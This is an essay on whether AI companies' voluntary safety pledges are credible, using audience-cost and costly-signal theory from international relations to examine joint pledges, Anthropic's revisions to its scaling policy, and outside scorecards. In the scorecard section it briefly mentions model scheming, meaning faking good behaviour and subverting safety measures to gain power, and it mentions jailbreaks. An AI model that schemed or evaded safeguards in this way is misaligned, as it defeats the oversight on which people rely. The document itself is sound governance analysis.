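# Audience costs and the credibility of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

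## How a public promise can bind the company that makes it

An audience cost is the loss a promise-maker suffers because people who heard the promise see it broken. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why one government would believe another's threat to go to war. It is also relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Since July 2023, when several of them made safety commitments at the White House, these companies have published promises that no law required, such as to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready. Such a promise is a pledge, whether it stands alone or is part of a longer document such as a responsible scaling policy, which ties a company's development of stronger models to safeguards.

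Outsiders cannot tell from a pledge alone whether the company means it. A company that intends to delay a dangerous model and one that intends to release it anyway can publish the same pledge, and both have reason to, since customers, recruits and regulators like to hear it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of commitment to behave ethically cannot on their own signal ethical intent. They are informative only if the companies that make them reliably behave that way. Companies therefore need a reason to keep their pledges, and the fear of audience costs is one possible reason.

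### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty for making it or breaking it. A costly signal is a statement or act that shows intent because its consequences would deter an insincere sender. The political scientist James Fearon applied these ideas to governments in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, give way or raise the stakes at any point. A leader who gives way suffers audience costs, which are penalties at home that grow the longer the two sides confront each other in public. An opponent can therefore infer something about a leader's intent from the decision to stay in. In the model, military strength that both sides can already observe has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, and the outcome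 depends on which leader would face higher audience costs for retreating.

Three years later, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they later back out, such as making a public threat. They send a sunk cost signal when they bear the cost immediately, whatever happens afterwards, as when they spend money mobilising troops. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

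A resolute state can show its resolve through a public threat without ever incurring the penalty for backing down, but that penalty has to be large. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Fearon's model in which a state wants to keep an object that a challenger may try to take. Suppose that an irresolute state, which would give way if challenged, values the object at *v*, and that looking resolute would deter the challenger with probability *F*. If states show resolve by burning money in advance, the irresolute state can expect to gain *Fv* by imitating a resolute one, so the sunk cost must be at least *Fv* to discourage imitation. If they show resolve by a public threat, an imitator incurs the audience cost only when the challenger comes anyway, which happens with probability 1 − *F*. The audience cost must then be at least *vF*/(1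 − *F*). With *v* at 100 and *F* at 0.8, the sunk cost has to be 80 and the audience cost 400. The resolute state has to spend the 80, but it never incurs the 400 because it never backs down.

A public promise does not burden those who mean it, provided that it would be ruinous for those who don't. A large enough penalty separates the sincere from the insincere, and it can also make even an irresolute state prefer standing firm to incurring the penalty. The second effect is the more interesting one for companies, since such a pledge would bind managers who never meant it, or who took over from those who did. Small penalties have neither effect. In the model of Sawada and colleagues, irresolute states then bluff and back down when tested, and the challenger cannot tell a serious threat from an empty one.

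### Four conditions for a pledge that holds

For a company deciding whether to break its word, the theory boils down to a rough test. The pledge holds if

A public promise can bind a company when the company expects to lose more by breaking the pledge than it would gain. The expected loss is the chance that someone notices the breach, multiplied by the chance that the audience does not excuse it and by the loss if the audience punishes it.

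This simplification treats the company as a single decision-maker, lumps all its audiences together and measures reputation in the same units as revenue, but it still helps show which quantity determines whether a pledge holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain 100 by releasing a model early in breach of its pledge, would lose 300 if punished, and has a 0.4 chance of finding its audience unwilling to accept an excuse. If the chance of notice is 0.5, the expected loss from the breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × 300 = 60, which is less than the gain, so the pledge fails. At a 0.9 chance of notice, the expected loss is 108 and the pledge narrowly holds. If a slightly better excuse lowers the 0.4 to 0.3, the expected loss falls to 81 and the pledge fails, even though the chance of notice is still 0.9.

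A public promise binds a company only if four conditions hold: outsiders can tell what would count as a breach, someone would notice one, the audience would not excuse it, and the company would lose more from it than it gained. The last three depend on the first. A company that promises to "act responsibly" has ruled out no particular act, so nobody can show that it broke the promise.

Fearon had voters in mind as the audience. A company's audience is its employees, investors, customers and governments. Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) makes it easier to extend his argument to these groups. Weeks argues that scholars underestimate how far leaders outside democracies answer to people at home, and that audience costs depend partly on whether domestic groups can and will coordinate to punish the leader and whether they disapprove of backing down. A chief executive who depends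 on a board and a few hundred hard-to-replace researchers is arguably closer to Weeks's autocrats than to an elected president.

### The evidence from international crises

Audience costs are hard to study because a leader who fears them will avoid empty threats, which leaves no punishment to observe. Survey experiments avoid this problem by using hypothetical crises. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. The experiments compared how people judged a president who threatened to use force and then backed down with how they judged one who stayed out from the start. Neither president fought, so any difference in approval came from making the threat and not carrying it out. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, and they grew with the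 level of escalation.

In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Trager and Vavreck measured presidential approval at every outcome of a standard crisis model, including war. They found that a president could make backing down so politically damaging that fighting a war the country would not win became the better political option. This strongly supports the fourth condition. They also found that cues from the political parties strongly shaped how people judged the president, which suggests that audiences base their judgments partly on what commentators say.

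It is less clear why people punish leaders for backing down. The usual explanation is that citizens want to protect their own country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes a test of this explanation in which some American respondents were told that the leader who backed down was foreign. They disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down too, though America's reputation was not at stake. If people simply dislike broken promises, that is mildly good news for companies' pledges, because outsiders with no stake in a company's reputation might still hold a breach against it.

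The historical record offers much less support for the theory. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence of audience costs. They give four reasons, and each has a counterpart for companies.

First, leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit them. They warn of grave consequences without specifying the time, place or trigger. Second, domestic audiences care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. By analogy, customers who like a new model may not mind that its release broke a pledge. Third, publics care about national honour whether or not anyone has made an explicit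 threat. Similarly, a company whose model caused a disaster would suffer for it even if it had made no pledge, so only the extra anger at a broken promise would count as an audience cost. Fourth, authoritarian governments that receive threats do not think about audience costs in the way the theory requires. There is newer evidence against this last point, though it comes from the public rather than heads of government. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,404 people in the United States, found that members of the public in a threatened country do perceive the costs that the threatening leader would face at home.

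Snyder and Borghard also list the excuses leaders make when they back down. Leaders may say that the opponent's act was not quite the kind the threat covered, that a minor gesture such as boycotting an Olympics already carried out the threat, or that the real response will come later. An AI company could similarly say that its model fell just short of the named danger level, that a lighter safeguard does the same job, or that the full safeguard is on its way. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found in experiments that the public punishes a president less for backing down if the president cites new information. This finding is worrying for AI pledges because the field changes monthly, so companies always have new information to cite, and some of it really is a good reason to change course.

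The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied both earlier and later great-power crises, published a similarly negative conclusion in 2012. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, reply that neither study can support so strong a conclusion. Both rely on documents, and a leader who planned to use a public speech as a binding commitment would have good reason not to write the plan down, since a public that learned of it might refuse to punish the leader for backing down. Historians also can't easily trace bluffs that leaders never made. These are fair points, but they defend the theory mainly by showing how hard it is to test, as Gartzke and Lupu partly concede.

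More usefully, they suggest looking at what the public knows. Most people know little about foreign policy, and if the press does not report a broken threat, nobody can punish it. Branislav Slantchev similarly argues that leaders can create audience costs only where institutions protect the media from political manipulation. The condition that someone must notice the breach therefore depends on both press coverage and the institutions that protect the press.

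Reviewing the literature in 2026, Sawada and colleagues find a body of findings consistent with audience costs, but less evidence that the costs are typically large enough to commit anyone. That seems right. People do disapprove of leaders who break their word, but a pledge's power to bind depends on whether they disapprove enough to change what leaders do, which is still an open question.

### From threats to promises of restraint

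Most of this research concerns threats, in which a leader says they will act. An AI safety pledge is closer to what the literature calls an assurance, in which the speaker promises to hold back. Fewer experiments have tested assurances, and their results are more mixed. Two studies, by Jack Levy and colleagues in 2015 and by Kai Quek in 2017, found that citizens punish a leader who breaks a commitment to stay out of a conflict or keep the peace. Makito Takei and Phil Paolino failed to replicate the 2015 finding in 2023.

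Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, then looked at reputation abroad. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a future scenario in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment, which was to a peaceful rise for China and to military restraint for Japan. Everyone rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's commitments in future. Because the build-up was the same for both groups, the design isolates the effect of the broken promise.

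Hearing of the broken promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and reduced the share of people likely to believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the fall of 5 percentage points in the share likely to believe its future commitments was not statistically significant. Americans seem to forgive an ally more readily than a rival. If the same is true of companies, people who admire a company will do little to hold it to its pledges.

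Takei found weaker evidence of other kinds of damage. Eight further comparisons covered support for the policy change, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and in the citizens. Only three showed a significant loss, and willingness to work with the government was not among them. So people may stop believing a promise-breaker but keep dealing with it. For a company that sells a product people want, losing credibility without losing business is a mild punishment. Takei also leaves open whether the prospect of audience costs makes promises more credible.

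A public promise may also fail to bind because the gain from breaking it is too large. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their paper concerns governments, and it considers an extreme case in which AI gives one state a lasting and decisive advantage over all others. A public promise reassures rivals in that case only if breaking it would cost more than even a highly aggressive government could gain by exploiting the advantage. Otherwise, such a government can make the promise, wait until it has the advantage, and then break it. Patell and Guest add that American voters may not want to punish a broken promise to an adversary when they benefit from the breach, and that other states can hold a country to account only while it still needs to deal with them.

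Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge change, or the same people come to want different things as power comes within reach. Sincerity today is therefore poor evidence of future intentions. They do not conclude that promises are worthless, since audience costs are unlikely to be zero, and a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible needs less reassurance than one that is certain it is.

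The extreme version of this does not apply to an AI company, at least for now, because the company remains subject to courts, lenders, chip suppliers and its own staff in a way that a globally dominant state would not be. The smaller version applies well enough. If the gain in the worked example rises from 100 to 400 and nothing else changes, the company comes out ahead by breaking its pledge, even if everyone notices the breach, nobody excuses it and the company loses 300. A pledge that held when the gain was modest can therefore stop holding because the gain has grown, even though its wording is the same. Yet a safety pledge is supposed to bind exactly when a company has something very valuable to release.

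### Promises and deeds

If promises are this fragile, a company might do better to show its intentions by paying for something now. *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory of costly signals to AI. It uses four mechanisms, Fearon's two and two added later. The examples in the table come from the report, and the two middle columns follow the definitions that Patell and Guest use.

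| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the price | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who backs out pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or at intervals | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

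CSET's own definition of a costly signal, one that costs the sender something if it backs down or fails to make good, strictly fits only the first row. This matters because only a cost that depends on later conduct gives a company a reason to behave well later. A company bears a sunk cost or an instalment cost whether or not it keeps its promise, so these costs can only reveal what sort of company was willing to bear them.

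The report's best-known example, Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, belongs in the third row. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the delay as a signal of restraint whose instalment cost was the future revenue Anthropic stood to lose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, that the report was unfair to OpenAI, and their dispute fed into the boardroom crisis of November 2023. The delay was a strong signal in that Anthropic gave up an early start in a market that turned out to be enormous, which no insincere company would do lightly. But it did not stop Anthropic from competing hard once Claude was out. Outsiders also had to take the company's word for its motive, since firms postpone products for many reasons.

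Anthropic took a larger step three years later. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, and a larger one than most pledges have required. But smaller-scale research continued, which reduced the sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

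That estimate measures the delay's effect on the world, not what the delay reveals about Anthropic. A signal can be a heavy burden for the sender and do almost nothing for anyone else. Still, a delay that barely moves the date of dangerous capabilities probably does not set Anthropic back much in the race either, and a company that cared mainly about looking careful might accept a setback that small. Patell and Guest make the same objection to sunk costs in general. The sender with the worst intentions may have the most to gain from seeming restrained, and so will bear those costs too. The delay was also partly a promise. The training run was to start in January, so most of the six weeks still lay ahead when Amodei made the announcement, and people outside Anthropic had no direct way to see when the training began.

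## What AI companies have promised, and what the wording lets them change

The pledges that AI companies have published since 2023 vary greatly in how easy it would be to recognise a breach. Some set deadlines that outsiders can check, while others depend on a judgement that only the company can make. Most also let the company change the terms, which makes it harder to distinguish a breach, where a company acts against a promise still in force, from a revision, where it changes the promise first and so formally breaks nothing.

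### The joint pledges

Companies have made three sets of safety promises together, each at an event that a government hosted.

| Pledge | Who signed | What triggers the duty | Who judges | How the terms can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Seven companies at first | A new model more powerful than the best so far | The company | The companies meant the terms to last until similar regulation took effect |
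| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Risks that reach the company's own threshold | The company | Each company can revise its own thresholds |
| White House, September 2026 | Six companies | Training or deploying a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The companies will meet regularly to set standards |

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. They promised to have experts inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained system) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish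 a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. They also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as publishing a report with a new model. But a promise to "prioritise" research rules out almost nothing. A more serious gap is that the companies did not explain how the results of red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could find that its model helps people build weapons and release it anyway without breaking its commitments.

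The July commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leaders could release its next model without being bound by them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023 changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. This covered flagship models from companies behind the frontier, but still excluded any model that only equalled its maker's best, however dangerous it was. Neither version explained how to measure overall power. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

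The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The signatories, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Of the three joint pledges, only this one forbids a release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so it can keep the promise by setting them high or raising them later.

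On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page pledge. News reports call it both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the pledge's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

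Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee, so they could easily recognise a complete failure to comply. Showing that a company's controls were too weak would be much harder. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a danger level at which a company must hold a model back. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", and without a legal penalty it relies entirely on audience costs.

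### If-then commitments and escape clauses

Companies' own policies can be more exact. Many of them rest on if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky set out in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The company names a capability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model reaches it. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the company delays the model.

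Anthropic went through these steps in 2025. The capability was giving significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. Testing did not settle whether a model had this capability. According to Anthropic (2026), its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. It switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution. If the safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back.

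So whether the "if" in an if-then commitment has been met may be a matter of judgment, and the company makes that judgment. The company can also change the "then". In the same month, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to a weapon. That may well be right, but the change left anyone who had relied on the old standard with a weaker one.

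An escape clause gives the company still more room. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggested one when it introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023. Under the wording quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a developer could continue scaling up its models if it believed that the risks from others doing so were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. This disclosure is the valuable part because it guarantees that people who can punish the company will find out.

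Later clauses were easier to invoke. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), trace how Anthropic's clause changed. The first version of its policy let the company loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it would then also make the case to the US government for regulation.

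OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of a responsible scaling policy, in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. The public acknowledgement keeps some of METR's idea, but OpenAI would be announcing that its own conduct was still acceptable, which is much more comfortable to announce. A critic would need to know how good the safeguards were at both OpenAI and the rival to show that OpenAI had misused the clause.

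### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can follow how its commitments changed. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept this promise but replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, and replaced lists of safeguards with general standards. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. These changes were defensible because the science is young and tests quickly go out of date, but they made a breach harder to recognise.

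Anthropic (2026) reports in its public record of changes to the policy that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, but nobody could dispute that it was a breach, because the promise specified a number of months. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains the most demanding measures, such as security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says of these measures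 that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new policy has two main parts besides these recommendations. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for itself, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. The reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale autonomous research. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

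On the first condition, the result is mixed. A missed Risk Report would be as easy to see as the late evaluations of 2024, and roadmap goals can have dates. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met a red-teaming goal in October, ahead of its target of January 1, 2027. But a dishonest company could publish its reports on time and put very little in them. Both tests for outside review also depend on judgements made within Anthropic's governance.

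Version 3.0 contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, which is roughly the one people had in mind when they wanted a promise to pause.

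It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and which makes no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic could reply that the pledge let each company set its own thresholds, and that it has reset its own. Since both readings are reasonable, an outsider could not prove a breach.

Only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect but does not have to give advance notice. Three smaller revisions followed within about three months. Version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic remained free to pause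 whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews and have a say in who conducts them, which partly answers the worry about Anthropic judging itself. Version 3.3, effective May 26, 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### Whether a promise should bind

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, argues that the original policy worked because falling short of a public standard would embarrass the company, and that it never depended on ironclad promises. Running the classifiers needed help from many teams with other priorities, and it was harder for them to refuse because leadership had publicly declared the goal. He believes that Anthropic's models resist misuse better than they would have without the policy. This amounts to an audience cost, with employees as the main audience. Karnofsky expects the roadmap to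 preserve much of the effect, though he admits that the threat of embarrassment is weaker than the threat of having to stop training new models.

Karnofsky also thinks that rigid promises can commit a company to the wrong action. The old policy directed effort towards preventing theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of more ordinary security work. Its higher levels implied defences against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could build in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by slowing down about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Anthropic adds in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument suits a company that wants to keep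 developing AI, but it may still be right.

Karnofsky's best argument is that if admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach such findings, but does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable ones. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold in version 3.0. This pressure on assessments is a problem for the theory of audience costs, because a heavy penalty deters a breach only if the company can't avoid the penalty by judging its own model generously.

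The obvious objection is that a company is not bound by a promise it can rewrite. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had asked Anthropic employees about the policy and said they were told more than a dozen times that it bound the company. The commenter considered the change a broken promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but denies that it can revise the policy at any time, pointing out that this revision took about a year of effort.

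That is evidence of friction inside the company, which outsiders can't see and different leaders might not feel. Karnofsky also asks people to judge revisions on their merits and not to presume that loosening a promise is bad. If everyone did that, a company could drop a promise without penalty whenever it had a good argument, and companies in a race will usually have one. A sensible audience might allow revisions but be more suspicious of them the closer they come to the time when the promise would start to constrain the company. By that standard version 3.0 looks suspect, given what Anthropic's leaders expected within two years. Karnofsky answers that waiting until the last moment would have been worse.

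Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but came to see it more favourably. They thought a pause was unlikely anyway and preferred candour to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new reports and roadmap, while noting that Anthropic still largely assesses itself and that other companies might weaken their promises without adding anything in return. Their judgement of the revision is fair, but it reflects very badly on the original promise, which had little credibility if informed observers already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The additions they suggest, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, would be easier to keep and to check than a promise to pause.

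Both sides can find support in a disclosure Anthropic made in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its old policy had used almost the same measure for its highest research threshold, the kind of threshold Karnofsky feared would force a pause. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause, and Anthropic itself announced that it had met it. This fits Karnofsky's claim that companies are more honest when honesty does them little harm, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to be frank with investors.

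Then, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It presented this and the training delay announced the same day as voluntary, so it showed some restraint after abandoning its promise to pause. It can also decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely, but outsiders cannot observe when a company's leaders start to believe that.

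## Who checks whether the promises are kept

A company that breaks a pledge loses nothing if nobody notices. Since 2023, most of the outsiders looking for breaches have been researchers, campaigners and journalists, who work mainly from documents the companies choose to publish.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked what AI companies were doing about safety. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". The site listed companies' commitments on a page separate from its scorecard, which rated companies on what Stein-Perlman thought they should do to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they had promised to do it.

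In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) scored Anthropic at 27%, Google DeepMind at 21%, OpenAI at 17%, and Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek at 5% or less each. Assessing models' risks counted for 27% of the total, and preventing scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power, counted for 21%. Supporting safety research counted for 14%, preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security 12% each, sharing information about risks 8%, and planning 6%. Over a third of Anthropic's score came from its support for safety research, which is weak evidence of whether it keeps its word.

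Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), admitted to not feeling great about the numbers but considered them better than any existing substitute. Someone has to recheck a list of promises whenever a company releases a model or rewrites a policy. This list depended on one person, who stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

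Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies against what they had promised. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of 16 signatories had met each indicator by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest.

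One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, the company must publicly identify such a team and publish evidence that it has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because their documents described safety assessments before launch and teams with the power to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, failed. Each pass adds about 3.3 percentage points to a company's score.

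The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to companies that had done nothing and to companies that had done the work but not disclosed it, so a zero does not mean that a company left its weights unguarded. Companies have a decent reason not to disclose their security measures in full, since doing so would help an attacker. They had also never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. But at least one company met each of the security indicators from public documents, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

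The high scores need to be read just as carefully. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but eight of the 16 companies got full marks despite making no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

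Stein-Perlman had run into the same difficulty a year after the first companies signed. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, from their reward programmes. Stein-Perlman told Transformer in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". A high score on a promise like this is therefore weak evidence of good conduct.

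Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and press reports, so that companies would control their own scores by deciding what to publish. This is fair to the companies, but it makes the method nearly useless for detecting broken promises. If an employee had revealed that a company skipped its red-teaming, the company's score would not have changed.

### Grading for reputation

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an open attempt to create audience costs. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants to counter competitive pressure by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

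Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The evidence covered 37 indicators, and each expert decided how to weight them. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades. It kept individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

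Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it.

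None of this changed the grades much. Anthropic's overall score was 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, down from 2.67 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers credited its detailed definitions and the outside reviews of its risk reports, which may well have some value. But an investor or recruit who looked only at the grades would not learn that Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise.

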